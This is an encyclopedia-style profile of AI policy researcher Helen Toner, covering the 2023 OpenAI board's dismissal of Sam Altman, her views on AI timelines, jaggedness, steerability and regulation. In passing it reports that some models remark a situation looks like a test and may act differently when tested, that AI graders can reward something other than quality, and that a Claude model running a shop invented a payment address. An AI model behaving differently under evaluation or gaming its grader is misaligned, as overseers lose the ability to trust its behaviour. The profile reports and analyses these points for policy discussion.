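# Helen Toner: career, the OpenAI board, and views on AI progress, regulation and China

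## Her career and the OpenAI board

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher on AI policy and the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. She became widely known in November 2023, when she and three other directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and she left the board by the end of the month. Most of her work, however, is about how fast AI is advancing, how governments should regulate it and how the United States should compete with China.

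Three terms recur in that work. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### From Open Philanthropy to CSET

Toner studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne and later earned a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. She began working on AI in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, where she was a senior research analyst. The organisation, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It makes grants for global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and preventing catastrophes from pandemics and AI. In a 2025 Clearer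 Thinking podcast interview, *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*, Toner recalled becoming the main person on AI policy just as the organisation wanted to expand in that field. She was most interested in the national security side.

She pursued that interest in Beijing in 2018, studying the Chinese AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. At the start of 2019 she moved to Washington to help found CSET. She told Clearer Thinking that the founders were betting policymakers would need more and better analysis of AI and national security than they were getting. She became director of strategy, and later also ran what CSET describes as a multimillion-dollar programme of grants for technical research.

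On 2 September 2025 she succeeded Dewey Murdick as interim executive director of CSET, which had a staff of about 50. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026. She became permanent executive director in June, and both her CSET biography and Georgetown University's staff profile, *Helen Toner*, now call her executive director.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy also gave CSET its founding grant of $55 million over five years, so Toner moved from the funder's staff to its grantee's. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a separate body, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The critics he quoted thought such funding pushed Washington to focus on speculative catastrophes rather than existing harms, and towards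 rules that would suit the established AI companies.

CSET's best defence is that its donors do not dictate what its researchers conclude. In a 2025 interview with CSET itself, Toner said that the centre has no house view and that its researchers can differ "even on hot-button issues". That answers the suspicion that donors dictate findings, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about their influence on the agenda, since a donor on that scale helps decide which questions get a well-staffed research centre.

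### What the board could do, and for whom

Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, she said she was invited because she had worked in AI policy for years, knew about China and national security, and had long taken artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and OpenAI exists to build it. Few serious people would discuss the idea when the company started.

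OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for compute, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in full control. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI warned investors in writing that this mission took precedence over profit. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone else.

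By the autumn of 2023, departures had left the board with six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were independent: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that it became feasible only once most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman.

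### November 2023, day by day

In the weeks before the dismissal, Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and then to the other independent directors, who asked him for supporting material. He sent the three directors a 52-page memo in an email that disappeared after reading. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

On Friday 17 November Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, to a video call, where the board dismissed him. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made up the majority. The only reason their public statement gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). They offered no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman,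 and he resigned in protest the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

On Saturday the 18th, executives and investors pressed for Altman's return. Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

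With that offer open to them, OpenAI's employees published a letter on Monday the 20th threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Late on Tuesday the 21st the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, initially without a board seat, under a new board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Toner announced her resignation on 29 November.

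Employees had a financial reason to sign, because a pending share sale would have let them cash out at a valuation of about $86 billion. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

### "Decoding Intentions"

A month before the dismissal, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They asked how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. Words alone are weak evidence, because a careless company can promise caution as easily as a careful one. A costly signal is a pledge or action that will lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if the sender backs down or was not sincere. Such a signal is informative because a bluffer would usually be unwilling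 to accept that loss.

"Decoding Intentions" describes four kinds of costly signal. A sender can tie its own hands, so that it bears a cost only if it breaks its word. It can bear a cost at the outset, regardless of what happens later. It can commit to a series of costs over time. Or it can bear a cost up front that it may later recover, depending on how it acts.

In a case study on private companies, Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. They credited OpenAI with publishing a long document on the risks of its GPT-4 model, but thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed that message by pushing competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until a similarly capable product was already on the market. They saw the delay as a credible sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting"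 that ChatGPT seemed to have set off, because giving up an early lead costs money.

Altman objected more to Toner having written the paper than to its theory. The New York Times reported that he told colleagues he had reproached her because criticism from a director carries unusual weight and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Sutskever, who was then collecting evidence against Altman, agreed with him about the paper and testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. The objection has some force. Toner's duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its image, but a director with doubts about a product launch can act on them more directly than by writing a think-tank report.

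### Why they dismissed him

In her first interview after Sam Altman's dismissal, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. The earliest popular explanation was that frightened directors had tried to stop a dangerous technology. Reuters reported that staff had warned the board in a letter about a breakthrough called Q*. Toner later told The Cognitive Revolution that this story was "totally false". She said the directors knew of the research, which later fed into OpenAI's reasoning models, but received no such letter. She had kept quiet about it because directors' duties of confidentiality outlast their terms.

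OpenAI's new leadership agrees with her on that point. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. According to Fortune (2024), the lawyers found "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. OpenAI's published summary says that the decision to fire Altman did not stem from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also says that the old directors acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that they moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. As the journalist Ronan Farrow discusses in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and wrote no report. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's summary of them.

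Toner gave her fullest account on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but all four directors eventually concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The same month, she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had complained to the board of a "toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers rejected the two women's claims in the magazine a few days later, citing WilmerHale, and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming and consistently collegial.

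More evidence came from Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Toner testified by video that no single event caused Altman's dismissal, and she described a pattern that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Altman denied on the stand that he was dishonest. Some of the allegations are much better supported than others.

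Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) recorded in their live coverage of the trial. Shivon Zilis, another former director, also testified that the board had no advance notice, and said that the whole board had objected. Zilis is close to Musk, but Taylor and Summers did not deny the lack of notice either. They argued that it mattered little because OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research project, on a model that had been available for more than eight months. It is therefore well established that the board was not told in advance, and the two sides disagree over whether a chief executive should have told it.

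The allegation about safety reviews is more serious, but there is less evidence for it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Dupré reports that Murati described a separate incident under oath. Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe him. The statement that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal therefore needs qualifying. The directors were not reacting to a dangerous model, but some of the falsehoods they alleged were about safety checks.

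Regulatory filings show that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. Toner says he never told the board. OpenAI called the ownership a temporary legal arrangement that gave him no financial interest, and changed it in 2024.

Toner also says that after "Decoding Intentions" appeared, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had at one point favoured it. There was therefore an effort to remove her, though a chief executive may fairly want a critic gone. The claim that Altman misrepresented anyone's views in the process still depends on the accounts of the directors who dismissed him.

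The accounts of Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati are not fully independent. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved because it "didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Murati's own testimony partly makes up for this, because she described what Altman had told her directly. Sutskever's evidence also ran against his financial interests, because he still held a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left.

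The same witnesses also criticized the board. Sutskever called the process rushed and the directors inexperienced. Murati, whose material had helped build the case against Altman, wanted him back. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

In May 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The suit was about the nonprofit's mission, so the result does not decide whether Altman misled his board.

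### The Anthropic call and the mission

On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* says that he identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. But in the transcript, he said he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

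Toner replied publicly that she had not brought the call about, and that Sutskever was wrong to remember the others as supporting a merger. Both accept that the call took place, but their recollections conflict on who arranged it and how warmly the directors received the proposal. OpenAI's lawyer evidently thought the matter useful, and asked Sutskever about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy and its links to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder, who is married to Anthropic's president. Those links are real, but they do not show that Toner acted for Anthropic.

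The other episode took place in a meeting after the dismissal, when executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would betray the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This sounded reckless to people whose jobs were at stake, but it is a defensible reading of the board's legal duty, since the directors were responsible for a public purpose and the company was only a means to it. Toner made the same point to the Wall Street Journal, accusing OpenAI's side of an "intimidation tactic" when a lawyer told the directors that they would breach their duties if they stayed and the company collapsed. Sutskever himself thought that destroying the company could serve the mission in some extreme case, but that this was "definitely" not one.

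### Whether companies can govern themselves

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments must set rules from outside. OpenAI had gone about as far as a company can to put the public interest ahead of profit. A nonprofit controlled it, and its directors had a duty to humanity and the power to dismiss the chief executive. In the language of "Decoding Intentions", the company had tied its own hands. When the directors dismissed the chief executive, staff and investors undid the decision in five days. Toner and McCauley argued that if such a structure fails, other companies' promises to restrain themselves deserve even less trust.

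Toner told Clearer Thinking that she thinks companies that need vast sums for data centres cannot ignore the people who supply the money. In her view, people who have bad things to say about a powerful figure keep quiet while they expect that figure to stay in power, since each of them would suffer for speaking alone. She also thinks that the more people who must accept a decision, the more blatant the misconduct has to be, so a board may be right on balance and still lose because its evidence is many small incidents rather than one scandal.

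The directors may have done the job badly. They gave the staff no evidence and Altman no hearing, and they had not prepared Microsoft. Toner's account of fear explains only part of the secrecy, because the board could have said more once it had acted. A more experienced board might have held firm and kept its employees. But Toner's conclusion holds even if some such boards could succeed, because outsiders still should not rely on a safeguard that depends on a few part-time directors outmanoeuvring a popular chief executive. She has since argued for outside oversight before Congress.

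## How AI is progressing

How soon governments need such oversight depends partly on how quickly AI is improving. Toner has written about this mostly in *Rising Tide*, a personal newsletter she started in April 2025, separate from her work at CSET. She expects AI to keep improving and to be very disruptive, but she distrusts forecasts that treat its progress as a single smooth line.

### Timelines

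Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, such as human-level performance. The first post in Toner's newsletter, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), compares what counted as a short or long timeline before and after ChatGPT.

Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing immediately, because safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous, and better security at AI companies could take decades. People with long timelines replied that nothing suggested such systems would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and that problems like bias and surveillance deserved attention instead. Toner thinks this was a sensible debate, with the burden of proof on those with short timelines. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016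 defending the claim that the chance of such AI by 2036 was more than 10%.

Sceptics have since moved their estimates earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord, who takes up her argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, notes that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. He cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose middle estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects faster progress. He said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Today's sceptics therefore give roughly the dates that enthusiasts gave a decade ago. If those dates were reason enough to prepare then, they still are, even for someone who agrees with the sceptics.

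Toner does not offer a confident forecast of AI progress. She told The Cognitive Revolution that she does not think of herself as having short timelines, if that means expecting superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before 2030. She still thinks advanced AI is likely enough to deserve a great deal of preparation. She avoids the term AGI where she can because experts use it in such different ways. "Human-level AI" is no more precise, but she likes that it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

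When someone shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that timelines had shortened only in technology circles. The reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. The physicists may not have known the latest models, but AI researchers may equally underestimate physics.

Even AI researchers disagree widely about when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord cites surveys in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them for forecasts. The predicted wait became about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the combined 80% ranges still ran from years to centuries.

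The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", is towards the early end of that range. It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly again. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050.

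These forecasts differ substantially even after allowing for their different milestones, so opinion has converged less than Toner's title suggests. Her practical conclusion is better supported, because even Erdil, whose median estimate is 2045, thinks an earlier date is as likely as a later one. Ord's median estimate is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

People who prepare early may still prepare for the wrong circumstances. Ord points out that the leading companies, the technology and the governments in power could all be different by 2035. This is a reason to favour work that would be useful in many possible futures. Much of what Toner recommends would be, including better ways to measure AI systems and more technical expertise in government.

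### How far current methods can go

Toner thinks people learn more by arguing about how AI will develop than by arguing about dates. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025), a talk also published as a newsletter post, describes three such disagreements. One is about how far developers can get with the methods behind today's chatbots, which first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. She compares possible technologies to the branches of a tree and asks whether developers are on a good branch or will have to go back and try another.

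Toner observes that AI progress over the past 10 to 15 years came from many small and medium-sized improvements rather than great breakthroughs, so more improvements of this kind to the current approach could go a long way. Researchers at AI companies told her that they still had several newer methods to scale up, such as training on images as well as text and training agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Wider use of AI also produces data for training later models.

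On the other side, the models of 2025 still invented facts, missed their own mistakes and were unreliable at their most impressive tasks. They also could not learn on the job as a new colleague does, for example by remembering a conversation in June that had seemed unimportant in January. Gains from the initial text-prediction stage of training were slowing, and further scaling cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

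Toner illustrated the dispute with a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR timed people on a set of tasks and then measured the length of task that different models could complete. That length was doubling about every seven months, a rate at which models would be able to complete month-long tasks by 2030. But METR counted a task as completed if the model succeeded half the time, and the chart would look much less impressive at a 99% success rate. The tasks were also self-contained problems in software and reasoning.

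More depended on reasoning training than on any other newer method, and Toner explained how it works in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The developer gives a model a problem, and the model writes out steps leading to an answer. Training then makes similar steps more likely in future if the answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong. The developer repeats this a vast number of times. Human graders would make that slow and expensive, but software can check a proof or test a program automatically, which leaves compute as the main limit. That is the main reason companies concentrated on mathematics and coding.

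A problem can have a definite answer that is hard to check. Toner's example is whether a certain series of reactions will produce a certain chemical, which someone has to test in a laboratory. Conversely, a poem written to a list of constraints has no single correct version, but a computer can easily check whether a given poem meets them.

Toner concluded that progress in 2025 and 2026 would depend on where else computers could grade answers automatically, and on how much skill in those areas would carry over to others. Developers were already using language models to grade work, which is possible because judging work is often easier than doing it. Toner, for instance, is a terrible designer but can tell a good logo from a bad one. The grader may, however, reward something other than quality. Her best guess was that automatic grading would spread to only a small proportion of what people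 want from AI, but that skills would carry over well enough for small, hand-made sets of examples to cover much of the rest. She did not know whether one set could teach a model to be a personal assistant, or whether booking flights and scheduling meetings would each need their own.

### Whether AI can speed up AI research

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of models might build a better one, and progress could accelerate sharply. Toner traces the idea to I. J. Good, a computer scientist who worked with Alan Turing and predicted an "intelligence explosion" some 60 years ago. Early signs of this had appeared by 2025. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models, made training a Gemini model 1% faster. In an informal survey by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, junior researchers and engineers reported that AI raised their productivity by 10–150%, and senior ones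 by 2–30%. The lead engineer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said that Claude had written about 80% of the tool's code.

Toner also lists bottlenecks that could prevent an explosion. People have to check AI's work for errors. A model that writes good code may lack the judgement to choose experiments worth running. And some experiments take time in the physical world or inside a real company. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, a tool that makes coding instantaneous only doubles the researcher's output. AI can therefore write a large share of the code while research speeds up only modestly.

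CSET held an expert workshop on the use of AI in AI research in July 2025, and Toner, Beers and colleagues published its findings in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). They treat it as established that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Observers disagree about where this will lead. According to CSET's summary, some expect fully automated research, which could speed up progress and make AI harder for people to understand and control, while others regard AI as one more software tool for researchers.

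The automated coder that the AI Futures Project forecasts would settle only part of this dispute. It would show that AI could take over the engineering, but a company might still need people to choose the experiments.

### Whether AI will remain a tool

Many sceptics of AI risk expect people to keep using AI as they use other technology. Toner quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who regard AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". She calls this a very reasonable starting point, because it described nearly every AI system in use when she spoke. If it stays true, the people using AI will matter far more than any goals a system has.

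But Toner gives several reasons why it might not stay true. Engineers assemble a smartphone from parts they understand, whereas an AI model is produced by a mathematical process that adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can explain the result part by part. Researchers say such systems are "grown, not built". Some models' output had begun to include remarks that a situation looked like a test, and tests can't show how a model normally behaves if it behaves differently when tested. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build systems that can pursue long, complicated tasks with little supervision.

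The commercial reason is the strongest of these, because it would apply even if AI had nothing like a mind. But it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say not only that people can keep control but that they *should*. Toner allows that society might decide against highly autonomous systems. She suggests a middle position, in which AI resembles a market or a bureaucracy. Neither is a person, but unlike a tool, each keeps running without waiting for someone to use it, and it makes sense to ask what it is optimising for.

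### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the unevenness of AI's abilities across tasks that seem equally hard to people. The term comes from a study that Ethan Mollick co-wrote, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped to popularise it. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argued that the unevenness may last even as AI keeps improving.

Her examples pair an impressive ability with a surprising failure. In 2024 the leading models answered about half the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science designed so that people cannot simply look up the answers. The same models struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In an online project called AI Village, a Gemini model sold merchandise and wrote a blog post about it. The post reported technical bugs, but nearly all of them were the model clicking in the wrong place.

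Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop for its staff, choosing the stock and setting the prices. When someone offered it $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said it would consider the offer but did not take it. It sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It once told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and red tie.

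Many people expect such gaps to close. Toner's clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school child and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Drawing on her degree in chemical engineering, Toner compares this expectation to knowing that hot and cold fluid will eventually mix to an even temperature. The fluid does even out, but its parts go through swirls and hot spots first. Similarly, the order in which AI gains its abilities will affect who gains power, who loses work and who is able to respond.

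Toner gives four reasons why the unevenness might persist. One is that computers can check the results of some tasks more easily than others. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning training, works far better for code than for business strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Even a plan for a child's summer is hard to grade, because it has to combine camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans.

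Another is context. A programmer can paste a code base into a model because it is already text. But Toner's colleague who manages CSET's finances has to use several clumsy university systems, know which guidance is out of date and stay on good terms with the people who can grant exceptions. Little of that is written down, and a model that learned it for Georgetown might have to start again elsewhere.

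In some settings, there are also people who want the AI to fail. Companies whose systems are open to the public face such opponents, as do armies, but a scientist using AI in the laboratory does not. Attackers can, for example, hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read, which is known as prompt injection.

Finally, much work is physical, including some that looks purely mental. An event planner can do most of the job online but does it better after walking through the venue. Robots can already mix and test some new materials, but other research depends on building a part, finding that it does not quite fit and working out why. Toner doubts that an AI without such hands-on experience could advise a chemist as well as a scientist with 40 years in the laboratory could.

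Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. Better AI graders could make more work checkable, and organisations could write down more of what their staff know. But attackers get better AI too, so the gap in AI's performance between safe and hostile settings could last longest.

Toner doubts that companies will soon be able to replace a remote worker with an AI and change nothing else. She thinks companies that reorganise their work around AI will probably do better, which would favour newcomers with fewer old habits and could shift power towards them. Teams of people and AI, which she calls centaurs, may stay useful for a long time because people can cover for AI's weaknesses. It would then matter how these teams are designed and how AI advisers influence people in power. She also wants researchers to develop AI's abilities in safety research and in defence against cyberattacks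 and disease now, because those abilities may not arrive at the same time as the dangerous ones.

The case for centaurs is weaker than the case for reorganising work. In chess, where the term comes from, a human partner improved a computer's play for some years, until the programs became so strong that the partner added little. People will be useful in a team only while they can tell where the AI is weak, and jaggedness makes its weaknesses hard to predict.

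### Testing the idea

Most benchmarks cannot show whether Toner is right. Epoch AI points out in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that they mostly test fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports. An AI can score well on them and still do poorly in messier, open-ended jobs. Epoch's polling found that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task, which fits her account.

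Experiments with messier work are a closer test. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin looked at vending-machine simulators, live events organised by the models in AI Village, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks, as Toner would expect. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

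AI could still improve fast enough to prove her wrong. The task lengths on METR's chart doubled about every seven months, but those tasks were self-contained, so the chart does not show how fast AI is improving at messy work. If AI's ability at messy work is only a year or two behind its ability at mathematics and coding, jaggedness will be brief, and a company might reasonably wait for it to pass instead of reorganising.

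Toner's idea about jaggedness needs a clear test. AI will probably always do oddly badly at some tasks, and a few such failures would not make jaggedness important. Her idea would be weakened if AI became as good at work that is hard to check or describe as it is at mathematics within months, if companies could replace remote staff with AI without changing how they operate, or if adding a person to an AI system usually made the results worse.

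### Steerability

An AI system may be able to do a task and still not do what people want. Researchers call the problem of making AI act as intended "alignment". In April 2025 Toner argued that its core challenge is steerability, meaning whether people can reliably direct a system at whatever goal they choose. She separates the question of whether a system is "steerable at all" from the question of which goal to choose, or "steered to where".

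Discussions of alignment often begin by asking whose values AI should follow, a political question on which people will keep disagreeing. Any answer is useful only if developers can make a system follow the chosen values, so people with opposing politics have a common interest in steerability. But steerability alone would not make AI safe, because a perfectly steerable system would follow a dictator's instructions as reliably as anyone else's.

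Toner says that AI systems are grown, not built, which helps explain why they are hard to steer. Developers cannot find and check the part of a model that holds its goal, so they have to judge the model by its behaviour, which is poor evidence if it acts differently when it detects a test.

Steering can fail even when nobody disagrees about values. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested how well language models rewrite text to a user's wishes. It represented both the request and the result as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities of the text, such as reading difficulty. A steerable model would change only the qualities the user wanted changed. The models tested also made changes nobody had asked for, and better prompts and further training did not get rid of the problem. Rewriting is a much narrower task than the ones that worry Toner, but the results show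 that a model can understand a request and still not carry it out as asked.

The distinction also helps clarify a more recent dispute over how much of the alignment problem has been solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes growing optimism among researchers, some of whom now think most of it has been. In 2019, leading figures were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Language models' grasp of human values is real progress, but a system can describe a value accurately without reliably acting on it.

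Toner's distinction between steering and values is somewhat blurred. No instruction covers every case, so a system that follows instructions well has to guess what the person would want in the cases left out, which takes some grasp of values. For example, a request to simplify a medical leaflet does not specify how much accuracy to give up. Developers therefore cannot finish the technical work before addressing any questions of values.

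## Regulation and the misuse of AI

Because AI is already widely used, Toner thinks governments have to act on what they know now rather than wait for researchers to settle their disputes. In *How to Govern AI* (2024), a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver, she said that even experts struggle to explain how AI models work inside and disagree about what intelligence is. For years many of them sorted AI into narrow systems, which do one task, and general ones, which could do everything a person can, but ChatGPT fits neither group.

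In the talk, she mostly proposed ways to learn more about AI. She wanted to require companies to disclose what they are building, what it can do and how they manage the risks, and to let outside auditors check their work, as Bloomberg reported in *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies* (2024). She also called for an AI incident reporting system like the one for plane crashes, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Such measures suit a government that is unsure how AI will develop, because the information will be useful whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous.

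### What she asks of government

In September 2024, Toner gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a longer list in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024). She told the senators that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". The House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025) records five recommendations she made to one of its subcommittees at a May 2025 hearing on trade secrets.

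| Hearing | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2024 | Developers of high-stakes AI | Disclose training data, test results, risk management, internal deployments (their own use of AI models, including unreleased ones), safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and real-world incidents |
| Senate, 2024 | Congress | Write into law the reporting rules for advanced AI that the Commerce Department was drafting |
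| Senate, 2024 | Federal science agencies | Fund research on AI safety and on how to measure AI systems' abilities and risks |
| Senate, 2024 | Congress and developers | Set up a federal authority to license independent auditors, and make the developers of some systems hire them |
| Senate, 2024 | Congress | Protect AI company employees who raise safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover |
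| Senate, 2024 | Congress and federal agencies | Simplify hiring and pay for more technical staff |
| Senate, 2024 | Congress | Clarify when developers, and the businesses that deploy their systems, are liable for harm |
| Senate, 2024 | Congress | Prepare stronger oversight to bring in as AI advances |
| House, 2025 | Government and frontier companies | Share more intelligence about threats, and expand voluntary testing for abilities that matter to national security |
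| House, 2025 | Congress | Check that companies are keeping their voluntary safety commitments, and compel disclosure if necessary |
| House, 2025 | Congress | Invest in secure hardware and highly secure data centres |
| House, 2025 | Congress | Let rival companies cooperate on safety and security without antitrust risk, and make it easier for them to vet staff |
| House, 2025 | Subcommittee members | Press companies on their cybersecurity |

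AI companies often reply that it is too early to regulate because the science of AI safety is young. Toner agrees that it is young, and told the Senate that there is no agreed method for comparing models' abilities or assessing their risks. But the companies keep building more capable systems, so a government that waits is letting them decide how much risk to take.

This supports disclosure more strongly than audits. Until researchers have reliable tests, an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises but not whether its system is safe. Measurement research therefore needs funding early, so that audits can assess safety too.

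Disclosure might also help spies. At the House hearing, John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that a government database of companies' security measures would become a list of targets for hackers. Toner answered that the public mostly needs different information from what companies need to protect. The most important secrets are the models themselves and the algorithms and data behind them, while outsiders need test results, the goals companies train their models to pursue, and facts about safety practices and internal use. Where the two overlap, she suggested that companies could report to the government through secure channels or let auditors inspect the material on company premises under a confidentiality agreement. Inspection on the premises better addresses Villasenor's objection because it creates no central database to steal.

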